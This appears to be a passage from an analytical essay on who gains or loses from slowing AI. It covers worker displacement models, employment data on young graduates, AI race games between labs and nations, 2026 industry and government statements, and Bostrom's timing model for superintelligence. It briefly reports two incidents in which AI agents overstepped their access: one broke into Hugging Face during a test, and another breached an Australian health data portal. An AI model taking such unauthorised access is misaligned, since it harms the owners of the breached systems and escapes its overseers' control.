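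The tax can also make staying on the island more comfortable, so some people put less effort into leaving, as Dina did. When Lehr and Restrepo allow for this, the best tax falls faster, and in some versions of their model it becomes a subsidy by 2020, to give people a reason to leave.

Based on these numbers, a twelve-month pause in AI would mostly postpone losses. If threatened workers moved to other work no faster than routine workers did, fewer than 3 in 100 would have moved by the end of the pause, and some others would have retired. The case for going slowly depends heavily on how fast workers move. Lehr and Restrepo also studied Colombia, which removed most of its tariffs within two years, starting in 1990. They found that removing tariffs this quickly would have been right only if workers could change industries at a rate of about 20% a year.

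Workers could find it easier or harder to adjust to AI than to the automation of routine work. They may retrain faster with AI tutors. But the model assumes that undisrupted occupations stay safe permanently, whereas a translator who retrains as a bookkeeper may find that AI soon automates bookkeeping too. In that case, even a delay that she uses well might only postpone her loss.

### A tax on use and a pause in development

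Lehr and Restrepo say that their argument in *Optimal Gradualism* does not support slower technological progress. If a machine costs 0.80 to make and is taxed at 10%, firms pay 0.88 for it, the wage is 0.88, and the government has 0.08 to give back to the public. If there is no tax but slower progress means the machine costs 0.88 to make, the wage is again 0.88, but the extra 0.08 is used up in making the machine and cannot be given back to anyone.

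Lehr and Restrepo estimate that if the technology for routine work had advanced at half the speed, total welfare would have been 0.42% lower, even without any tax on automation. In their model, faster progress always raises total welfare when the best tax is already in place. A pause in training new AI models slows progress itself, so it looks like a worse way to protect jobs than a tax on using AI at work. A pause may still be justified on safety grounds, which Lehr and Restrepo's model leaves out.

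Lehr and Restrepo maximise a utilitarian total, which gives everyone's well-being the same weight and assumes that an extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one. But they count well-being by family. Each household in the model is a dynasty whose members care about their descendants as much as about themselves, and every new generation starts work on an undisrupted island. So if a clerk never recovers her old wage but her daughter earns more than she otherwise would have, the daughter's gain offsets part of the clerk's loss. Freya and Goran might not accept that as an account of their own interests.

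The model also has no shareholders. The technology earns no profit, and all undisrupted workers gain equally from it. The model therefore leaves out much of the conflict over AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* notes that automation tends to shift income from workers to the owners of capital.

However, if households in the model voted on the best tax, each in its own interest, the tax would lose by about 72% to 28%, even though it maximizes total well-being. It would win under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's system, which weights votes by each voter's stake in the decision, if stakes were calculated from the model's own measure of well-being.

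### Whether slowing down could help everyone

In Lehr and Restrepo's model the market is efficient, so the tax that helps the clerk must make someone else worse off. Beraja and Zorzi (2022), in *Inefficient Automation*, argue that the market is inefficient because firms automate too fast. Displaced workers find new work slowly and can borrow little against their future earnings, so money matters most to them in the first few years. Automation lowers their incomes in those years, and firms don't take this into account when they decide how fast to automate.

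Economists call an outcome like this inefficient, meaning that some feasible change could make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The government in Beraja and Zorzi's model therefore slows automation even if it does not want to redistribute income. They find that the best speed is considerably lower than the market speed, and that the best policy raises welfare by 4%. Slowing automation still brings important gains when social insurance is generous.

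*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) gives a different reason firms might automate too fast. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, but the firm that laid them off bears only a fraction of the lost sales. With ten equal firms, it bears a tenth and its rivals bear the rest. A tax equal to the other nine tenths would correct this. If the government returned the revenue to the firms, the displaced workers would get none of it, and the firms' profits would rise to what they could earn if they all agreed to automate more slowly.

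These models are relevant because people could share an interest in correcting an inefficiency. If Beraja and Zorzi are right, there is some slower pace of automation, with some way of sharing the proceeds, that nobody would have reason to vote against. An actual pause would not necessarily meet that condition. The 4% is a gain for society as a whole, and an investor or an editor could still lose from the policy that achieves it.

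### Who is losing work so far

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data up to June 2026 from a fixed set of US firms that use the payroll company ADP and together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, then compares employment by age in these groups since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

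The sample showed no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among people aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall had been 15%. Experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall.

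Firms reduced their employment of young people by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers, in occupations where people mostly use AI to help them work. This fits the distinction between people whom AI replaces and people whose output it raises, though the two may be in the same profession and differ in age by twenty years.

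Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. In their regression, young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Controlling for remote work reduces this difference only to 15 points, but controlling for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves it to 9. They say education could be a rival explanation, or it could be part of how AI has its effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. With controls for education, remote work and interest rates together, the estimate is 8 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

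*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looks for the same trouble in the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households. Fairlie and Wu reasoned that unemployment among new graduates is especially high in summer, and that 2026 might be the first year AI use at work was widespread enough to matter. But graduates' unemployment in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for the season, and it did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting people who say they want a job but don't meet the official definition of unemployment adds nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate shows no statistically significant increase either.

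The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a café is missing from the exposed occupations in the payroll data, but she isn't unemployed. Such cases could be common. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) cites New York Fed figures for the second quarter of 2026 that put unemployment among recent US graduates at 5.6% and underemployment (working in a job that doesn't usually need a degree) at 42%, though one quarter's figures can't show how much of that is due to AI. A gap that has widened gradually since 2022 also wouldn't produce a spike in one summer. And if AI is holding back young people without degrees as well, comparing graduates with them would hide part of the effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree.

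AI may not be the only reason young workers are struggling to find jobs. The Harvard economist David Deming, in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), notes that hiring of junior staff began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared, and he thinks remote work is the likelier cause. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more available. A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, described in Entrepreneur's *Everyone Blames AI for the Gen Z Job Crisis*, found that AI had a smaller effect than a shortage of job openings. Between April 2023 and late 2025, the shortage added 2.9 percentage points to unemployment among 18- to 24-year-olds, while employers' shift towards AI-related roles and more specialised skills added 1.1.

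The pattern by age also appears outside the United States. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First*, the Bank of Korea found that South Korea had 285,000 fewer workers aged 15 to 29 in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that 94% of the fall was in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their 50s rose by 173,000 in those industries.

### How large the losing group is

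The payroll figures give a rough upper estimate of how many workers have lost out. People aged 22 to 25 are less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI. If their employment in those occupations had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, the sample would have had at most about 1.2% more workers. This estimate assumes that AI explains the whole gap. Some of the people who would have filled those jobs are probably working elsewhere, so the number without work is likely to be smaller. Fairlie and Wu's results are compatible with almost no workers losing out, or with a group that their survey couldn't detect because it was too small or because its members had found other jobs.

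A survey of 1,250 US workers gives a similar figure. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% said they had received a promotion related to it. The survey has not been peer reviewed, and 3% of 1,250 is fewer than 40 people. It also can't count people who missed out on jobs that firms never advertised, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues find most of the effect.

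The people who have lost work to AI so far are a small minority of workers, far below the 28% in Lehr and Restrepo's model of routine jobs. If everyone voted based on what AI had already done to their own job, the majority would probably not favour slowing it down. But each member of a small group can still lose a lot. When Lehr and Restrepo applied their model to competition from Chinese imports, disrupted workers were only 1.6% of the US workforce, and each lost the equivalent of 10% to 12% of consumption.

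Current job losses may also be a poor guide to future ones, which are what a vote on slowing AI is about. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) argues that automation's job losses show up before the jobs it creates. If so, early figures make the net effect look worse than it will be. But AI is still improving, and the occupations it can take over in five years may not be the ones it can take over today.

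### Where workers agree and where they divide

Workers share some interests in the pace of automation. In Lehr and Restrepo's results, both groups do better with automation and the best tax than with no automation, so neither has reason to want a permanent ban. They would probably also agree on advance notice, since a firm timetable would save Emil thousands of dollars and cost the editor very little. Everyone deciding on a policy needs to know how quickly displaced people can find new work.

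Once workers know the timetable for automation, they divide over whether to slow it at all, because a delay that protects one worker's wage holds back another's. They don't divide by occupation. A 50-year-old software engineer whose output AI raises and a 23-year-old graduate who can't get a first job in software may have opposite interests in the same pause. A professional association would therefore be a poor place for the kind of preliminary ballot that Goodin and Spiekermann propose, since its older members may be gaining from the technology that keeps younger ones out of work.

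Workers who are all losing out to automation can still disagree about how long to delay it. None of the four translators would lose income from a one-year pause, and three would gain. But Freya will have retired after three years, and Emil will have finished retraining after four. Extending a four-year moratorium to twenty years would save Goran another $240,000. Freya and Emil would earn nothing more from the extension, and they would wait sixteen more years for any other benefits AI could bring them.

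## AI companies and nations

How much an AI company gains from a pause depends on what its rivals do, whereas a translator's gain depends mainly on her own plans. A company that stops training new models for a year while its rivals continue will probably lose customers to them, but it may lose very little if they all stop. Countries that want to stay ahead of each other face the same problem. Two rivals can therefore have opposite interests in a slowdown even when they agree completely about what AI will do.

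### A leader and a follower

Suppose two companies are trying to build a very powerful AI. The leader is ahead, the follower is close behind, and each can either slow down or race. Coming first is worth 10 units to a company, coming second is worth 2, and a catastrophe costs each of them 20. These values are invented, and so are the rules:

- If both race, the follower has a one in four chance of overtaking the leader.
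- If only one races, it comes first.
- If anyone races, there is a probability r of catastrophe. It is the same for one racer as for two, since one dangerous system is enough.
- If both slow down, there is no catastrophe and the leader stays ahead, but the delay costs each company 1 unit.

The table gives the average payoffs, with the leader's first.

| | Follower slows | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
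| Leader slows | 9, 1 | 2 − 22r, 10 − 30r |
| Leader races | 10 − 30r, 2 − 22r | 8 − 28r, 4 − 24r |

For example, if both race and there is no catastrophe, the leader can expect 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8. With the risk of catastrophe included, this becomes 8(1 − r) − 20r, or 8 − 28r.

The leader does better if both slow down than if both race, even when the risk, r, is zero. In that case it gets 9 from a joint slowdown and 8 from a race, because the slowdown protects its first place. The follower is certain to come second in a joint slowdown, so it prefers one to a race only if 1 is greater than 4 − 24r, which requires a risk above 12.5%.

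A company may also want an agreement and still break it. If the leader slows down, the follower can race alone and expect 10 − 30r, so it has reason to keep the agreement only if the risk is above 30%. The leader has reason to keep it at any risk above about 3%. The next table shows how these incentives change as the risk rises.

| Risk from racing | Leader: both slow / both race | Follower: both slow / both race / races alone | Result |
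|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 / 6.6 | 1 / 2.8 / 8.5 | Only the leader wants a joint slowdown |
| 20% | 9 / 2.4 | 1 / −0.8 / 4 | Both want one, but the follower would break it |
| 40% | 9 / −3.2 | 1 / −5.6 / −2 | Both want one and would keep to it |

Even at 40%, each company slows down only if it expects the other to do the same, because slowing down alone would give it a payoff of −6.8.

At a risk of 20%, the leader and the follower are both better off slowing together than racing, though the leader gains far more. This satisfies the jury theorem's assumption of shared interests, provided that the choice is between both slowing and both racing. At a risk of 5%, the assumption fails. If the risk is 20% but the follower believes it is 5%, the follower has misjudged its own interest, and better evidence about the danger could show the two rivals that they would both benefit from slowing together.

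The follower's choice also depends on how much second place is worth. If it is worth 6 instead of 2, the follower prefers a joint slowdown when the risk is above about 7%, and keeps to it when the risk is above about 17%. Sharing AI profits would be one way to raise the value of second place.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) studies a more detailed game with similar payoffs. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, and the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence can exceed the value of winning. The model also includes the leader's head start and how much luck affects who wins. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, evidently describes the same model and lists its four outcomes. Both players may pause, both may race, or both may want to pause but fear that the other won't. In the fourth outcome, called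 Subversion, the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. Subversion can't happen in the table above, where racing is always the best response to a racer, but it can happen in the more detailed game because a leader that pauses still has some chance of winning.

Fear of catastrophe may not deter a company that expects its rival to go ahead anyway. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the first company to deploy human-level AI receives

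L = (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I,

where V is the value of the technology, S is the share of the market that goes to the second company, π is the probability that the AI does what its makers intended, D is the cost of a catastrophe and I is the investment. But D is a global cost, so the second company suffers it too. If someone is going to deploy the system in any case, and the odds of disaster are the same whoever does it, D appears in the payoff for being first and in the payoff for being second. It then cancels out of the comparison, and the company decides according to V, S and I.

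### Racing to the Precipice

A company in a race can give up a little safety without giving up all of it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competitors would give up. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so skimping on safety makes a team faster. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

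A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity". When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the expected gain is εse/μ. Against this, the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain and the cost are equal:

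s = μ/(en), or full safety if μ is at least en.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The table gives the probability of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
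| Everybody's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

With two teams, full enmity and no information, each team's expected payoff is 0.25, because it has a one in two chance of winning and, if it wins, a one in two chance of success. If both teams kept to full safety, each would get 0.5. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to do so, even though they are complete enemies and each chose its safety level rationally.

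More information makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows its rival is right behind it has a strong reason to cut corners, whereas a team that knows nothing has to weigh its chances on average. Inspectors verifying a slowdown could therefore increase the danger by revealing how close the race is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need for an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), rivals can observe a company's internal capabilities only after a deployment lag, so a company that secretly broke an agreement could use that time to get ahead.

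The 2013 model leaves out any losses from delay. In it, safety work slows a team relative to its rivals, but if every team is careful, nobody loses anything by waiting. So the model can't be used to judge when a slowdown is too long.

### What the companies said in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was mainly asking for more scrutiny. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that frontier developers publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator to review them. In an essay with the same title, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

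In July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the letter stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" for pacing progress across the frontier, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as the blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, saying that AI development might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) summed up the companies' position as a need for a slowdown that no single lab could risk starting.

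Amodei went further in September with "We Must Pace the Frontier". He worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, and about an incident in July in which a group of OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with an employee's access, companies in democracies would agree on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would then try to coordinate with China. Amodei thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

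Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He also promised to accept the same kind of evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* fairly describes this as support without a policy. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the proposal. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta considered an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary.

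These positions partly fit the leader and follower game. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that the others will struggle to catch up. Those two made the clearest commitments, and Zuckerberg, whose company is further back, saw no need for a slowdown. The positions of Musk and Hassabis are harder to explain this way, since a follower gains from a joint slowdown only if the risk is fairly high. They may believe that it is, but agreeing with an essay is weak evidence of this because it doesn't commit them to anything.

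A company can support a joint slowdown and still race until there is one, because racing is its best response while its rivals race. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company was asking for regulation while Alex Bores, a New York assembly member, pointed to its efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would have required outside audits. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require.

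### Whether the leaders want to shut out rivals

Critics offer a simpler explanation for Amodei's essay, which is that a slowdown would serve Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everybody to slow down. He accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but doesn't think the companies should set its pace. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would stop new companies from growing, because only established ones could afford to comply. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a similar complaint about safety tests for open-source models, which anyone can download and run. If testing drove those models off the market, their users would have to buy access from a company like Anthropic.

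The payoff table supports part of this. The leader wanted a joint slowdown even when there was no risk, so Amodei's request for one is poor evidence that AI is dangerous. The table doesn't show that he is insincere either, because a leader who fears a catastrophe would ask for the same thing. People may be right to suspect any policy that insiders support, but insiders can support a good policy for selfish reasons.

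Amodei replied in a second essay on 30 November. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that his proposed law would cover only frontier companies. It would let states impose stricter rules and leave companies liable for the harm they cause. A company that wanted the law to protect it would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. Exempting smaller companies answers much of the worry about start-ups. It does less for a company about to reach the frontier, since the rules would begin to apply just as it became a serious rival.

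How much the leader would gain also depends on the kind of limit. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. If every company waits equally long, a rival three months behind stays about three months behind, which benefits the leader. He also wants regulators to be able to block models that pass a capability threshold without a matching improvement in safety. The leader would reach that threshold first. If companies shared their safety research, the others could catch up while the leader waited, but if each had to pay for its own, the poorer ones might never get past the threshold. The accusation of shutting out rivals is therefore strongest when there is a threshold and companies keep their safety research private.

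His other reply is that Anthropic has often "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" to be cautious, a claim quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Most recently, it delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, without waiting for anyone else. It also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead.

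This is better evidence of sincerity than the essays. A leader who only wanted to protect its position would ask for a joint slowdown and keep racing in the meantime, since slowing down alone gives it the worst payoff in the table. But the evidence is weaker than it looks. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see training begin. Meanwhile the company kept selling new products: it released two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. On the day the delay made headlines, the shares rose about 7%. (An index provider was adding them to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise says little about the delay itself.)

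Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic delayed something. In October, in a filing made before it sold shares, the company had already told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month and that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. A false statement in that filing could have led to legal trouble. Anthropic has probably accepted a real but modest setback, which suggests that some of its concern is genuine but does not show whether the rules it wants would be fair to everyone else.

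### The United States and China

Amodei wants democracies to slow down together while keeping their lead over autocracies "as large as possible", according to his September essay, quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He would keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China, and he thinks a global agreement to pause is unlikely. He puts the US lead at no more than six to twelve months in most cases, so a long pause by American companies alone would erase it.

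President Trump has refused to slow down at all. The New Indian Express reports that he called fear of AI a "hoax" within days of the essay and later said, "Whoever wins AI, wins." His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that "nothing else would matter" if China took the lead. Both remarks imply that second place is almost worthless, the assumption that leaves the least room for an agreement. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, thinks that Amodei makes a similar assumption without enough argument when he warns about a Chinese lead. A small advantage in models might not outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and other sources of national power.

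If the United States is the leader, the payoff table implies that it should welcome a slowdown that freezes its lead. Trump's refusal makes sense if he expects China to keep racing whatever it promises, or if he thinks delay would be very harmful and the danger is small. His government has nevertheless held up some American models. In July, Fortune reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had delayed the full release of another after officials examined its capabilities.

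China is behind in AI, which gives it reason to be wary of proposals to slow down. When American officials went to Switzerland in 2024 to discuss the dangers of AI, the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as an academic concern and soon turned to US export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the Chinese naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". Still, the two countries agreed later in 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Alberto quotes a 2026 passage from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve American dominance. The criticism has some basis, since the plan combines a slowdown with measures designed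 to keep China behind.

An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai interprets Anthropic's earlier conditional offer to pause as part of the company's long-term positioning. It also notes that a pause would need both the United States and China to take part, under conditions each could verify.

Verification may be the hardest part. The New Indian Express compares AI with nuclear weapons. The 1963 test ban treaty covered tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which they couldn't. Later treaties capped missiles that satellites could count. A data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions. At a risk of 20%, the follower in the table would break an agreement if it could do so unnoticed, so whether the two countries can act on a shared interest might depend on good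 monitoring.

After a summit in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. On 11 November, the Russian state news agency Sputnik quoted Bessent in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as saying that the work had begun. He expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release.

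Neither the US nor the Chinese government has agreed to slow AI. Experts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, not joint rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought this might be close to the most the two countries could agree on, because China is near enough to believe it can catch up. The dialogue could still affect the pace of AI, because accident reports are evidence about the risk, r. A follower that learns the risk is 20% rather than 5% has reason to want a joint slowdown. The New Indian Express makes a similar point about the four-outcome model, in which the follower stops racing when it decides a catastrophe would be worse than it had thought, not when its chip supply falls. The newspaper counted three paragraphs on chips in Amodei's September essay and one sentence on sharing incident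 data with Beijing.

### Countries outside the race

Most countries have too little computing power to be a leader or a follower. They can't slow or speed up frontier AI development, but its results still affect them. In 2026, Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, VOA reports.

Suppose such a country would gain B from safe AI, whoever built it, and would lose K in a catastrophe. A joint slowdown removes the risk r but delays the benefits, which costs the country d. It is better off with the slowdown if

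B − d > (1 − r)B − rK, which is to say when r > d/(B + K).

If B is 5, K is 20 and d is 1, the country gains from a slowdown at any risk above 4%. The follower's threshold was 12.5%, because it also had to give up its chance of coming first. A country with no such chance can therefore be more likely to support slowing AI than one that is nearly in front. But if it loses 4 units from delay instead of 1, its threshold rises to 16%, and it is harder to persuade than the follower.

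Many poor countries could lose a lot if AI is delayed. People with few doctors may gain more from a reliable medical assistant than people who already have good hospitals. None of the statements from Washington, Beijing or the AI companies described above includes an estimate of how much these countries would lose from a slowdown. The loss could be large or close to nothing, depending on what is holding them back.

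If AI will eventually discover a better treatment for malaria, delaying the discovery by a year would mean another year of preventable deaths in a country whose clinics are ready to use it. Another country may have too few nurses and passable roads to deliver even the treatments that already exist. If fixing that takes ten years, delaying the discovery from the fifth year to the sixth would affect few patients there.

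Poor countries also have different interests in slowing AI because they earn their income in different ways. One that earns much of its foreign currency from call centres could want a slowdown so that it has time to find other work for their staff, while one that imports software and translation would wait longer for cheaper services. Citizens of the same country may also be on both sides, as members of the same profession are.

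A country's interests also depend on the kind of slowdown. A pause in training frontier models would leave today's models in use, and a country that had hardly begun to use them could keep benefiting from them for years. Limits on who may use models or buy chips would hurt it sooner, as would rules that removed free open-source models if its hospitals and schools couldn't afford the alternatives. A poor country might then reasonably support Amodei's waiting period and oppose a ban on open models, though both would count as slowing AI.

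Nobody is required to consult these countries about slowing AI. A US referendum would count only American voters, and the dialogue on AI has only two members. Including these countries' voters could shift the majority interest toward or away from slowing AI, because poor countries with much to lose from delay would vote on the opposite side from those with little to lose.

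## The old, the young and the unborn

A 20-year-old and an 80-year-old may have opposite interests in slowing AI, even if they have the same job, savings and nationality, because the younger person can wait for a safer system and the older one may die before it arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works out when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and concludes that the best date differs from person to person. He often finds an early launch to be best, which surprised some of his readers because he is best known for warning about human extinction.

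In this paper, Bostrom takes a person-affecting view that counts only people alive now, though most such views also count people who will be born whatever we choose. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts possible future people, for later work. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so forgoing superintelligence is also dangerous.

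### Whether to launch at all

Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching. A person can expect L₀ more years without superintelligence and L₁ years if the launch succeeds. If it fails, which happens with probability x, everyone dies at once. Launching raises her life expectancy if

(1 − x)L₁ > L₀, which is to say when x < 1 − L₀/L₁.

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, roughly the world average, and L₁ at 1,400. Healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries have about a 0.07% chance of dying in any given year, and someone who kept that chance forever would live about 1,400 years on average. With these values, the highest risk worth taking is 97%. This figure is based on average years of life and compares launching now with never launching, which is a poor alternative.

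The table applies the rule to three invented people. It also includes a case where success adds only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves hard to cure. Bostrom gives the figures for 40 years, and the others follow from his rule.

| Highest risk worth taking | Hana, 60 years left | Ivan, 40 years left | Judith, 9 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success gives 1,400 years | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| Success adds 20 years | 25% | 33% | 69% |

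If success brings 1,400 years of life, all three would rather launch at almost any risk than never launch, so they share an interest. If it adds only 20 years and the risk is 50%, only Judith wants the launch. Whether their interests conflict therefore depends partly on a forecast of how much medicine will extend life.

### How long to wait

Safety research may lower the risk, which gives people a reason to wait. Bostrom assumes that the initial risk p₀ falls by a fixed fraction g each year. Before the launch a person has the same chance of dying every year, m₀ = 1/L₀, and after a successful launch she has a much lower one, m₁ = 1/L₁. The best delay is

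t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g),

or no delay at all if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less.

To derive this, let P be the risk remaining at a given moment. Waiting a little longer lowers the risk at a rate of rP. It also exposes her to the chance m₀ of dying before the launch. She loses the long life this way only if the launch would have succeeded, so the expected loss is m₀(1 − P). She should launch when this loss equals the reduction in risk, apart from a small correction, m₁, for the life she enjoys while waiting. That happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and the logarithm gives the time it takes to fall that far.

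Suppose Hana, Ivan and Judith agree on every fact. The risk is 20% today, it falls by 10% a year (so r is about 0.105), and success gives everyone 1,400 years. For Ivan, the expression in brackets is 0.2 × 0.1304/0.0243, or 1.07. Its logarithm is 0.071, and dividing that by 0.105 gives a best delay of 0.67 years, or about 8 months. This matches the 8.1 months in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. For Hana, the expression is 1.53 and the best delay is 4 years. For Judith, it is 0.39, so she should want an immediate launch. Bostrom did not calculate the results for Hana and Judith, or those in the next table, which gives the average number of years each person can expect.

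| Launch date | Hana | Ivan | Judith | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1,120 | 1,120 | 1,120 | 3,360 |
| In 8 months | 1,127 | 1,121 | 1,058 | 3,306 |
| In 4 years | 1,142 | 1,104 | 783 | 3,029 |

If the three vote on two dates at a time, each correctly judging their own interest, launching in 8 months beats each of the other dates by two votes to one. Yet launching now gives them the most years in total, because Judith would lose 337 years from a four-year delay, while Hana would gain only 22. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted voting, Judith would have about fifteen times as many votes as Hana.

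With these numbers, anyone with fewer than about 37 years left should want no delay. Since the world average is about 40 years left, many people would fall on each side of that threshold. If success adds only 20 years to each life, the disagreement grows, because Hana's best delay rises to about 17 years and Ivan's to about 11, while Judith still wants none.

### The constant death rate

The stakes in the last table are misleading because they assume a constant yearly chance of dying, when the real chance changes with age. Hana, with 60 years left, would have a 1.7% chance of dying each year, more than twenty times the figure Bostrom gives for healthy people in their early twenties. If she is instead 20 and has a 0.1% chance of dying each year until she is 40, then under the condition for launching she should wait at least twenty years, by which time the risk from launching would be down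 to 2.4%.

Judith's answer is the same if she is 80 and has a 5% chance of dying this year instead of 11%. She should then accept any launch with a risk below 32%, and the risk is only 20%. But she has less at stake, because at these rates she would lose about 120 years from a four-year delay. Hana would gain about 95, so weighted voting would give Judith only a quarter more votes than Hana.

The same problem affects the world average. If 170,000 people die each day, about 0.8% of the world's 8 billion people die each year, less than a third of the 2.5% that the model assumes. With 0.8%, the formula gives a best delay of about 11 years instead of Bostrom's 8 months. The true figure is lower than 11 because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but it would still be years. So even someone who accepts all his moral assumptions has a stronger reason to wait than his simplest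 model implies.

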